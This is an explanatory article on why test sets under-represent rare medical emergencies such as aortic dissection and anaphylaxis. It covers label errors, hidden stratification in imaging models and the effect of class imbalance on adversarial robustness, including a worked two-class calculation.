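# Rare medical emergencies and adversarial robustness: why test sets miss dangerous weaknesses in clinical AI

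## Rare emergencies, test sets and adversarial weaknesses

Clinical AI systems are programs that read a patient's symptoms, test results or scans and suggest a diagnosis, a level of urgency or a next step. Developers judge them mainly by their scores on a test set, a collection of past cases with known answers. These scores mostly reflect the conditions that are common in the test set, and some of the conditions that kill fastest barely appear in it. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Poor test coverage and poor robustness can both affect a patient with a rare emergency whose record is incomplete, misleading or odd.

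*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates the problem with a benchmark built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at one Boston hospital. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, starts with the triage record and the patient's history, orders tests one at a time at a price, and then writes a diagnosis, which a second language model grades from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues ran ten openly downloadable models on 400 of the visits. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest mean grade, 3.33, but was right only about half the time. It also missed 30.2% of the 139 patients with a time-critical diagnosis, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had a slightly lower mean grade, missed 24.5%.

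Seven of those 139 patients had an aortic dissection. Missing all seven would raise a model's rate of dangerous misses by five percentage points and lower its overall accuracy by less than two. A hospital can't tell from either published figure how the best-scoring model performs on aortic dissections.

### Two emergencies

An aortic dissection is a tear in the inner layer of the aorta, the body's main artery. Blood pushes into the wall and opens a false channel, which can spread along the vessel, block the arteries that branch off it, or burst. Surgeons usually operate when the dissection involves the ascending part of the aorta, next to the heart (type A). When it doesn't (type B), drugs are often the first treatment. Most patients feel sudden, severe pain in the chest or back. But a dissection that blocks an artery to the heart can look just like a heart attack, and one that blocks an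 artery to the brain can look like a stroke, as Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego explain in *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026).

*Aortic dissection incidence, management, and outcomes* (Saricilar, Smedberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sweden had 9.32 new aortic dissections per 100,000 adults in 2023, up from 6.56 in 1999. Of the 15,946 people in the study's registers, 23.3% died before hospital admission.

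The rate per emergency visit matters more for a test set. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, reviewed 630,275 visits to eight emergency departments in southern Sweden and confirmed 80 dissections, or about 12.7 per 100,000 visits (one in 7,900). Eggleton and colleagues put the rate at one in 980 among patients with chest pain and no injury. Wundram, Falk and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments*, counted 5.24 type A dissections per 100,000 emergency patients in Berlin. They suspected that the true number was twice that, because pathologists at six of the city's hospitals had found 12 unsuspected cases in 1,598 autopsies. The doubling is a rough guess, since those hospitals autopsied only about 6% of their dead.

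Estimates of how often clinicians first miss a dissection vary widely. Eggleton and colleagues cite a systematic review with a rate of 33.8%, the scoping review *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection* gives 15% to 39%, and *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection* cites reports from 14% to 78%. Schönbeck and colleagues studied acute aortic syndromes, which are dissection and two related disorders of the aortic wall. They counted a miss when emergency staff discharged the patient or admitted them without a scan that could show the problem, and found 16 misses in 98 cases. One in six is probably a fair figure for a modern department with a CT scanner nearby, since the higher rates come partly from older studies.

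Delayed diagnosis harms patients, though how much is less certain than the usual figure suggests. In Sweden the median time to diagnosis was 19 hours for the missed patients and 2 hours for the rest. Within 90 days 38% of the missed patients had died, against 18% of the others, but with only 16 missed patients that difference could be chance. Clinicians often quote a death rate of 1% to 2% per hour. *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection* traces that number to data from the 1950s and gives a newer one, from an international registry in 2022: 0.5% per hour over the first two days for type A patients who had no operation. That is about 11% in a day, whereas Eggleton and colleagues cite 47.3% for untreated type A dissection. The figures may differ partly because the sources count different numbers of the earliest deaths. Doctors who mistake a dissection for a heart attack also typically give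 anti-clotting drugs, which make the dissection bleed more.

Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction of the whole body. After contact with a food, a drug or insect venom, immune cells release histamine and other substances that widen the blood vessels and make them leak. The patient may have some combination of hives, trouble breathing, vomiting and a collapse in blood pressure. The first treatment is an injection of epinephrine (adrenaline). Pühringer, Jilma and Herkner (2023), in *Population-based incidence of all-cause anaphylaxis and its development over time*, estimated about 46 cases per 100,000 people a year worldwide, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 103. The interval is wide because the 46 studies they pooled used 37 different definitions.

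Anaphylaxis is far more common per emergency visit than dissection. Rongdet, Saligupta and Lao-Araya (2026), in *Epidemiological shifts and temporal trends in emergency department anaphylaxis management*, confirmed 647 episodes in 224,410 emergency visits at a university hospital in northern Thailand, or 288.3 per 100,000. That is more than twenty times the Swedish rate for dissection, though the two hospital systems differ too much for an exact comparison. None of the Thai patients died. *Expanding the Immunologic and Neuronal Landscape of IgE‐Mediated Anaphylaxis* reports 0.47 to 0.69 deaths from anaphylaxis per million people a year.

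A miss rate for anaphylaxis comparable to the one for dissection is hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a figure on treatment. *Acute Allergic Reactions and Severe Anaphylaxis* reports that only 21% of children and 7% of adults who have anaphylaxis outside hospital receive epinephrine before they arrive. Some of the others had no injector or were afraid to use it, so the figure measures more than failure to recognise the reaction. Once staff recognise it, they treat it quickly. At the Thai hospital, the share of patients who got epinephrine in the emergency department rose from 87.5% to 98.3%, and the mean wait for treatment fell from 16.3 to 10.3 minutes. Most of the remaining danger is probably to patients whose reaction nobody identifies in time, and a triage program would need to catch them.

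### Training sets, test sets and sensitivity

A machine-learning model learns from a training set of past cases, each with the correct answer. Developers then run the model on a test set of cases they kept out of training and compare its answers with the correct ones. The possible answers, such as "dissection" and "no dissection", are called classes. The prevalence of a condition is the share of cases that have it.

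Medical diagnoses usually follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few diagnoses account for most cases and many account for very few. In Wu and colleagues' Boston data, the fifteen most common diagnoses account for about a third of visits, while the more than 3,000 diagnoses outside the top thirty account for 60%. Common diagnoses are called head classes and rare ones tail classes.

For an emergency the number to look at is sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system catches:

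sensitivity = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

The false-negative rate is the share of true cases a model misses, so sensitivity and the false-negative rate add up to one. A model that caught five of the seven Boston dissections would have a sensitivity of 71% and a false-negative rate of 29%. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all answers that are correct. If 13 of 100,000 emergency visits involved a dissection, a program that always answered "no dissection" would have an accuracy of 99.987% and a sensitivity of zero. Eggleton and colleagues also warn that a dissection model's accuracy can exceed 99% even when it misses every case.

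Real systems can come close to this situation unintentionally. *Machine learning in diagnostic support in medical emergency departments* describes 19 algorithms that predict outcomes for emergency patients from blood tests and nurses' records. The developers trained them on a random 80% of 9,190 admissions and tested them on the rest, about 1,840 patients. The algorithm for death within seven days reached an AUC of 91.4%, meaning it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 91.4% of the time. The algorithm for safe discharge reached an AUC of 87.3%. At the Swedish rate per visit, a test set of about 1,840 patients would contain 0.23 aortic dissections on average. Admitted patients are sicker than the average visitor, but even at five times that rate the expected number is only about one. These good scores are therefore almost no evidence about whether the discharge algorithm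 would send home someone with a torn aorta.

### Where misleading input comes from

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. An adversarial weakness is a failure that appears when someone searches for a perturbation that makes the system err. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) traces the discovery of such weaknesses to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that small, structured changes to a picture could make an image classifier fail badly. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to find such changes. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each input value increases the model's error, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that does. Later methods need no access to the model's internals. The attacker sees only the answers and changes the input step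 by step until the answer flips. Researchers often report the result as robust error, the share of cases for which at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer.

In a clinic, misleading input can come from a deliberate attack, from an accidental change, or from a patient who is naturally atypical.

The argument that people would deliberately attack clinical AI rests on financial incentives. According to Eniolade's summary, Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that an altered input could win approval for a fraudulent insurance claim or get a scan past an automated screening flag. They showed that such attacks were feasible in several areas of medicine, with changes too small for a clinician to notice. The argument still applies to billing and claims review, but it fits the emergency room poorly because it is hard to see who would profit from altering an input to hide a dissection.

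Accidental changes happen on every shift, as when a loose electrode adds noise to the electrocardiogram (ECG) or a nurse types an abbreviation. When Wu and colleagues searched only the triage field for chest pain, they found 4,546 visits, fewer than half of their eventual 9,302, partly because staff had written "CP" or "C/P". A keyword filter is much cruder than a language model, but records do vary in this way. Relatives add variation too. Suppose a man has sudden, tearing pain between the shoulder blades and his daughter remarks that he always gets like this when he is anxious. Her remark should not change his need for a scan. But if she says that he has had the same pain every week for ten years, that is evidence that makes a dissection less likely. A clinician therefore has to decide which changes count as perturbations before anyone can test for them.

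A naturally atypical case needs no alteration. Schönbeck and colleagues describe a patient over 80 who had fallen and lain on the floor for a long time, complained of no pain and had signs of infection. Staff treated a urinary infection and found the dissection after 71 hours, when an irregular heartbeat prompted an ultrasound of the heart. Another patient, in their forties, had a tender upper abdomen and chest pain that began on the toilet, went home with a diagnosis of gastritis and came back the same day. Of the patients whose dissection was missed, 43.8% had symptoms outside the usual list, compared with 10.8% of the others.

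In machine learning, a natural adversarial case is a real, unaltered case that people read correctly but models tend to get wrong. The Swedish patients do not strictly qualify because they misled doctors too, and a model might do better or worse on them. The limited evidence suggests that the question of whether a patient is having a heart attack can mislead both doctors and models. Seven of the 16 missed patients had a working diagnosis of heart attack or threatened heart attack. Wu and colleagues found that once a normal blood test seemed to rule out a heart attack, their language models did not order the CT scan that would have shown a dissection.

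Deliberate attack is therefore the least plausible of the three sources for these emergencies, but the attacker's method is still useful for testing. Small variations arise constantly in an emergency department, and a tester who searches for the harmful ones may find them before they appear in a real patient's case.

### Rare in the population, rare in the data, atypical in presentation

People often use "rare case" to mean three different things. The condition may be rare in the population, it may be rare in the data that developers train and test on, or the patient may have an atypical presentation, meaning symptoms that differ from the usual ones. Each can occur without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

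Aortic dissection is rare in the population, but it can be common in a dataset if researchers seek out cases. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of diagnostic models, with 2,560 dissections among 29,388 patients, or about one in eleven. All 20 were case-control studies, in which researchers choose patients with and without the disease instead of including everyone who arrives. Choosing patients this way fixes the shortage of cases, but it does not ensure that the dataset includes the patient on the floor with an infection.

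Atypical presentations can be common. In the Boston cohort, 1,887 patients, one in five, came in with breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and a physician recorded chest pain only later. Time-critical diagnoses were slightly more common among these patients than among the rest (18.8% against 15.8%), and most time-critical diagnoses in the cohort were heart attacks, a common disease. A rare disease can also be missed even when its presentation is typical. One of the missed Swedish patients had sudden back pain that spread to the chest and that morphine did not relieve. The patient scored the maximum of three points on a standard checklist for dissection, but staff suspected a clot in the lungs, and the diagnosis took 19 hours.

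Anaphylaxis can combine these properties. Rongdet and colleagues found skin signs such as hives in 95.4% of episodes, so the typical patient is fairly easy to recognise. The remaining 4.6% were about 30 episodes in eight years, or 13 per 100,000 emergency visits. Anaphylaxis without skin signs was about as rare at that hospital as dissection is in southern Sweden, and a test set with many anaphylaxis cases could easily include none without skin signs.

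Hospital records contain few cases of a rare disease and even fewer of its unusual forms, which the labels often do not distinguish. This can lead to hidden stratification, in which a model performs poorly on a subtype but no score shows it. A model that has learned from so few examples may also change its answer when the input changes slightly. Its errors on these cases barely affect its average score, because nearly all the patients in the test set have something else, and the test set contains too few of these cases to show how often the model fails on them.

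## How rare emergencies go missing from medical data

A patient with a dissection becomes a case in a test set only if a hospital sees the patient and a doctor makes the diagnosis and writes it down. Software or a clerk then has to turn the record into a label, and the developers have to keep that label and put the case in the test set. Cases drop out at every step, and unusual ones probably drop out most often.

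### Patients, diagnoses and the random split

Some patients never enter the data. In the Swedish registers, 23.3% of people with a dissection died before a hospital admitted them, so no dataset of admissions can include them. Other patients are recorded under the wrong diagnosis. The patient in southern Sweden who went home with gastritis came back the same day, so the staff had a chance to correct the record. Had the patient gone to another hospital, or died at home without an autopsy, the first hospital's database would still list a case of gastritis. A model trained on that record would learn to associate the symptoms with gastritis, and a test that included it would mark "dissection" as a wrong answer. Datasets of recorded diagnoses miss the hardest cases in this way, so they probably make dissection look easier to recognise than it is.

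Then there is plain rarity. Suppose a developer sets aside a random 10,000 emergency visits as a test set. At the rate from southern Sweden, the expected number of dissections is

10,000 × 12.7 ÷ 100,000 = 1.27

The actual number varies between random draws and approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of drawing no dissections is e^(−1.27), or 28%, and such a test set contains no information about dissection. The chance of drawing exactly one is 36%, in which case the model's measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. The chance of drawing two is 23%, and of three or more, 14%. The developer would need about 23,600 visits to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Anaphylaxis is easier to include. At the Thai hospital's rate, 10,000 visits would include about 29 episodes, though only 1.3 would lack skin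 signs.

Collecting more visits adds rare emergencies slowly. The Swedish study's 630,275 visits contained 80 dissections, so a developer who trained on 80% of the visits and tested on the rest would have about 64 dissections to train on and 16 to test on. Of the 16 patients whose aortic syndrome the staff missed, about three would be in the test set. Stratified sampling, which divides each class between training and test sets in fixed proportions, prevents a random split from giving either set too small a share of a class, but it works only for labelled classes. If painless dissections weren't labelled separately, the number in the test set would still depend on chance.

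Benchmarks for language models can also contain very few cases of a rare emergency. About one in 980 patients with chest pain and no injury has a dissection, so 400 random visits from this group would include 0.4 dissections on average. The Boston benchmark had seven in its 400 test visits. Its sample evidently favoured dangerous diagnoses, since 35% of the test visits had a time-critical diagnosis, compared with about 16% of the full cohort. Readers can't infer such numbers from the size of a benchmark, so developers who make claims about dissection need to publish the number of cases.

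### Labels from billing codes and reports

Few developers can read hundreds of thousands of records by hand, so they usually take labels from diagnosis codes or use software to search the text. For a rare disease, even a very low rate of wrong codes is enough to spoil the labels. If clerks entered the code for dissection by mistake at one visit in 5,000, perhaps because a doctor had ordered a scan to rule it out, 100,000 visits would produce 20 false dissection labels and about 13 real cases.

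The definition of anaphylaxis also varies from study to study, so the same patient may get different labels. Suppose, to illustrate how wrong labels affect a test, that codes find 70% of the true cases and that 60% of the coded cases are real. Of the 29 true cases in 10,000 visits, the codes would find 20 and miss nine, and they would add 13 patients who had something else. A perfect model would then appear to raise nine false alarms and miss 13 of the 33 coded cases, giving it a measured sensitivity of 61%.

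The nine missing patients would also differ systematically from the patients who were found. Someone with hives and a swollen face is likely to get the right code, while someone who collapses without a rash may be recorded as having fainted or had an asthma attack. Searching the text instead of the codes can miss patients too. The keyword search in Boston found fewer than half of the chest-pain visits.

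CXR-LT is a series of public competitions in which teams train models on a long-tailed collection of chest X-rays. In *CXR-LT 2024*, Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025) describe the second round, in which rule-based software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. They compared the software's labels with six annotators' manual readings of 406 reports. On average over 26 findings, 71% of the software's positive labels were right, compared with 56% for pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) and 19% for pneumonia. For GPT-4o, by now an old language model, the figures were 79% on average, 87% for pneumothorax and 44% for pneumonia.

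These percentages cover only false labels, so they leave out true cases that the software missed. The annotators read the reports but not the images, so any finding that a radiologist overlooked or thought too minor to mention is missing from the handmade labels as well.

### Merged and discarded classes

Dataset builders also have to choose which findings to label. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, and their own dataset has labels for 45. Nineteen of the 45 were new that year, and the organisers added a finding only after checking that it occurred often enough to evaluate reliably. The rule is reasonable, because one image is too few to estimate a model's sensitivity, but it keeps the rarest findings from affecting the score.

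The organisers of the third round had to fit an existing Spanish collection, PadChest, to a list of 30 classes. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* that a radiologist merged synonyms and clinically overlapping labels, and dropped labels that had no clear equivalent on the list. An image whose only abnormality was off the list received a zero for all 30 classes. Dong and colleagues warn against reading such an image as normal, but in training it still serves as a negative example for every class.

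The 2024 organisers had a related problem with a class called "No Finding", which meant only that an image showed nothing on the current list. When the list grew from 14 classes to 26, some images in that class turned out to be possible cases of the 12 new abnormalities. The organisers replaced the class with "Normal", for reports that mention no heart or lung abnormality.

Ten of the 30 classes in 2026 were new, and *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says they were chosen for their high prevalence. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 round has a class for aortic dissection. Leaving it out is partly sensible, since doctors confirm a dissection with CT and a plain X-ray can look normal. But if the collection includes X-rays of patients with a dissection, they may be labeled "aortic elongation" or marked negative for every class.

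Expert review can also remove cases. For an additional test of findings that the models had not seen labelled in training, the 2026 organisers picked 159 candidate images from an American collection. Two radiologists agreed on 30 of them and disagreed on 53, and a third radiologist accepted 49 of the disputed ones, which left 79 images in the test and excluded 80. Dong and colleagues suspect that this selection favoured textbook examples, which may be one reason every model scored higher on these images than on the Spanish ones. Infarction (tissue that has died for lack of blood), one of the six findings, appeared in three of the 79 American images and in none of the 305 Spanish ones.

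### Scores on common and rare findings

The competitions grade models by average precision. For each finding, a model ranks the test images from most to least likely to show it. Each true case is then assigned the share of true cases among the images ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of those shares, and it equals 1 if all the true cases come first. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

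In 2023 the list had 26 findings, and the four best teams scored between 0.349 and 0.372. In 2024 the main task had 40 findings, with 258,871 training images and 78,946 test images, and the four best teams scored between 0.277 and 0.281. The 2024 leaders still scored 0.370 to 0.373 on the original 26 findings, so the drop of about 0.09 in the top score came from adding rarer findings to the test.

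Lin and colleagues also split the 2024 results by how often each finding occurred in training. The winning model scored 0.567 on findings in more than 10% of images, 0.263 on those in 1% to 10%, and 0.136 on those in fewer than 1%. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours, was one of the rare findings. At the standard cut-off, three of the four leading models missed at least 99.6% of the images with that label. An embolism often leaves no clear trace on a plain X-ray, so better training data could only partly fix this.

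In 2026 the models trained on 142,928 images with labels from reports. Radiologists had reviewed the labels of the 1,620 images for development and the 1,400 for the final test. Dong and colleagues report these average precisions for the six leading teams:

| Final rank | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
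| 2 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer. Every team did much worse on medium-frequency findings than on common ones. Below 1%, the pattern is less regular, and the winner's score of 0.826 on the very rare findings looks like a large exception.

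The last column matches the mean score for six findings in the class-by-class results, including hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid together around the lung. The six teams' scores on hydropneumothorax were 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008. Teams would get these scores if the test set held only one such image and they ranked it 1st, 77th, 333rd, 6th, 111th and 125th. One X-ray therefore seems to account for about a fifth of the winner's score in that column.

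Besides emergencies such as pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen, often from a perforated bowel), the column also includes the azygos lobe, a harmless variation in lung anatomy. The second-ranked model scored 0.958 on the azygos lobe and 0.143 on pneumothorax. Without the azygos lobe, the model's average for the very rare findings would drop from 0.328 to 0.201.

Models score lower on rare findings than on common ones partly because precision depends on how common a finding is. A model that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other images has a precision of 69% if a fifth of the images show the finding, but only 8% if one in a hundred does. To see whether models are also worse at recognising rare findings, researchers need a test set with the same number of images of each class.

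*GazeLT* (Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such sets. With standard training on images from the US National Institutes of Health, a model recognised 41.9% of images from classes with more than 1,000 training patients and 1.7% of images from classes with fewer than 100. On the other set, the figures were 50.3% and 2.2%. When Bhattacharya and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in training and used recordings of where radiologists look on an X-ray, their model recognised 41.7% of rare-class images in the first set and 48.9% in the second. It did as well on rare classes as on common ones, but still missed more than half of the rare-class images.

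### Hidden stratification

Even when a case stays in the data through all these steps, a model's failure to detect it may not show in the results. At the Thai hospital, a model that caught every anaphylaxis episode with skin signs and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 95.4%. If the only label is "anaphylaxis", nobody could tell from that score that every missed episode lacked skin signs.

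Hazy Research (2020), a group at Stanford, illustrates the cause with a model that has to separate two classes, each with large and small subgroups. Training reduces the average error, so the model learns a boundary that suits the large subgroups. The small subgroups end up on the wrong side of it, but the average error stays low.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and tried three ways of finding it. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test cases by subclass, which fails for any subclass they don't think of. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes and may overlook one that affects very few cases. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar cases and compares the groups' error rates,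 and a person then has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

Schema completion revealed a weakness in a hip fracture model with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. The difference for subtle fractures was statistically significant, but it is based on roughly four missed cases.

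The example closest to an emergency comes from an audit of a well-known type of model on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it missed often had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, which means they had already been diagnosed. The model's AUC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the untreated ones, while the published figure for the whole class was 0.87. The model had evidently learned to look partly for the tube, and it did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

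Software could partly reproduce this discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by how the model represented them internally. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group. The same method produced almost no useful separation on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute hidden stratification to four causes, which can occur together: a subclass may be rare, have unreliable labels, look subtle, or lack a misleading clue that usually accompanies the disease, such as the drain. A model can also do poorly on a common subclass. In the bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease was the most common of the abnormalities they examined, yet the model's AUC on it was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. The disease is hard to see, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these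 cases as abnormal. Metal implants were much rarer, but the model detected them easily, with an AUC of 0.98. A later study of mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, found that models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape, even after adjustment for age, race and breast density.

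Medical datasets make it hard to isolate one cause, so Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in the conference version of the paper, created the problem on purpose in a collection of everyday pictures. They trained a model on broad categories after removing three quarters of the pictures of one subclass from the training data. Removing mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71%, but accuracy on their broad category fell only from 87% to 82%. Removing dolphin pictures lowered accuracy by 14 points on dolphins and four points on their category. Adding noise to a quarter of the mountain labels instead lowered accuracy on mountains to 73%. This is good evidence that rarity and bad labels can each cause the failure alone, at least in everyday pictures.

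### A model that held up

Hidden stratification can be avoided. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial program trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the test set of 2,557 studies. For simple pneumothorax, the program's AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside and can quickly kill, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The program also performed about as well in patients without fractures and in those without air under the skin, two other signs that a model could use as shortcuts.

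The largest drop, to 0.968 for simple pneumothorax, was in patients lying down or half upright. Position was the only one of the four tested characteristics that the developers had not labelled in training. Seah and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help, but a pneumothorax is harder to see in a patient who is lying down, which could explain the drop just as well. The radiologists may also have overlooked some of these cases, in which case the true drop would be larger.

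There are other reasons for caution. The company that sells the program funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were on secondment to it, though Oakden-Rayner, another author, had no such tie. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 49 of them showed a tension pneumothorax. Seah and colleagues also counted a subgroup as no worse if its AUC was unlikely to be more than 0.05 below the overall figure, a wide margin for a program with an overall AUC of 0.981. The measured differences were much smaller, so the result for drains is probably sound. Later evidence is also encouraging. The company's software caught 94.5% of tension pneumothoraces in a test on nearly 1,000 patients at four American hospitals, according to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*.

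The contrast with the model that relied on drains suggests that developers can avoid a known shortcut if they label it and have enough cases with and without it. This approach is much less promising for subtypes that nobody has recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise notes that, for tissue images, developers can check a subset only if they have the data that identify it. For dissection, somebody would have to record whether each patient had pain, where it was, and what else could have explained it. Even then, a test set with 16 dissections would have only a few patients in some of these groups and none in others.

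## Why models are easier to mislead on rare classes

A test set with enough dissections would show how often a model misses them, but not how close it came to missing the ones it caught. When one class is far more common than another in the training data, training tends to move the decision boundary toward the rare class. Rare cases then lie close to the boundary, and a small change to the input can push them across it. A short calculation shows this for an idealised two-class problem, and several groups have seen similar effects in datasets of small everyday images. There is much less evidence from medical data.

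### Standard and robust error

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, define two error rates for a classifier f, a case x and its correct answer y:

standard error = Pr( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = Pr( f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε )

Here δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means it changes no single input value by more than ε. For images, researchers often set ε at 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Since δ can be zero, robust error is never lower than standard error. The difference between them is the share of cases that the classifier gets right but that a permitted change would make it get wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this difference the boundary error in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*.

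Nobody can try every δ, so researchers search for a harmful one. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that raise the model's error and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range. AutoAttack is a tougher test that combines several attacks. Any of these searches can miss a harmful δ, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness.

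### The two-class calculation

Cho and colleagues analyse a problem with r common cases for every rare one. Each case has n measurements, each drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η for common cases and −η for rare ones. The classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and labels the case common if the total is positive.

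All the measurements are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weights. With weights of 1/√n, the weighted sum also has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is +√n·η for common cases and −√n·η for rare ones, and the classifier's dividing line is at −b.

Let Φ(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The classifier then gets a rare case wrong with probability Φ(−√n·η + b) and a common case wrong with probability Φ(−√n·η − b). Common cases count r times as much in the average, so ordinary training amounts to choosing the b that minimises

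r · Φ(−√n·η − b) + Φ(−√n·η + b)

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means that

r · exp(−(√n·η + b)² ÷ 2) = exp(−(√n·η − b)² ÷ 2)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

b = ln r ÷ (2√n·η)

If the classes are equally common, ln r is zero and the line lies midway between them. As r grows, the line moves toward the rare class, so the model misclassifies more rare cases but avoids a larger number of errors on common ones.

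An attacker who wants to hide a rare case adds ε to every measurement, which moves the weighted sum by √n·ε toward the common side. The robust error on the rare class is therefore

Φ(−√n·(η − ε) + b)

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer attacks each training case and trains the model on the altered version. In this problem, the altered classes have their centres at ±(η − ε) instead of ±η, and the same calculation gives

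b = ln r ÷ (2√n·(η − ε))

This b is larger because η − ε is smaller than η. The altered classes overlap more, so more cases could belong to either class, and "common" is the better guess for those cases.

Cho and colleagues' theorem gives the rare-class errors that result from these two values of b, for any ε between 0 and η. It follows that whenever r is greater than 1, adversarial training leaves the rare class with a higher robust error than ordinary training does.

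### A worked example

Suppose that √n·η is 3, ε is half of η, and r is 1,000, which is close to the ratio for dissection among patients with chest pain and no injury. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so ordinary training sets b at 6.91 ÷ 6 = 1.15 and adversarial training sets it at 6.91 ÷ 3 = 2.30.

The attack moves each case by 1.5 units. After ordinary training, the average rare case is 1.85 units from the line separating the two classes, and the average common case is 4.15 units from it. After adversarial training, the average rare case is only 0.70 units from the line, so the attack moves it across.

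| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare class, standard error | 3.2% | 24% |
| Rare class, robust error | 36% | 79% |
| Common class, standard error | 0.002% | under 0.001% |
| Common class, robust error | 0.4% | 0.007% |

If the classes were equally common, the robust error would be 6.7% for both after either kind of training. As imbalance grows, the rare-class robust error rises, and it rises more after adversarial training. At r = 10, it is 13% after ordinary training and 23% after adversarial training. At r = 100, it is 23% and 51%. Adversarial training still lowers the robust error averaged over all cases, as it is designed to do, from 0.44% to 0.09% at r = 1,000.

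The example also applies when there is no attacker. If a group of rare patients had signs half as strong as usual, their average case would lie exactly where the attack moves the average rare case, and an ordinarily trained classifier would miss 36% of them. Random errors, such as those from a loose electrode, would matter much less in this example. With 100 measurements, moving each one up or down by ε at random would raise the rare-class error only from 3.2% to 3.4%, because most of the changes cancel out, whereas weaker signs all shift the measurements in the wrong direction.

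The calculation assumes that the classifier has learned exactly what both classes look like, which nobody can expect from 64 dissections. It also assumes that the developer accepts the line that minimises average error. Moving the line back to the midpoint would cut the rare-class robust error to 6.7%, but raise the common-class robust error to the same level. Both kinds of training give the measurements the same weights here, so the rare class's disadvantage comes entirely from the position of the line.

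### Small pictures with an artificial tail

Real networks also learn which features to use, so Cho and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10-LT. This is a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Researchers make it by discarding pictures so that some classes become much rarer than others. In the main experiments, the most common class had 50 times as many training pictures as the rarest.

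Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised overall accuracy under attack across the ten classes but lowered it on the rarest class. This agrees with the corollary, but only for a weak attack (ε = 2/255). At the usual 8/255, Wu, Liu and colleagues found that PGD reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT to 0.00%, so adversarial training couldn't lower it further on any class.

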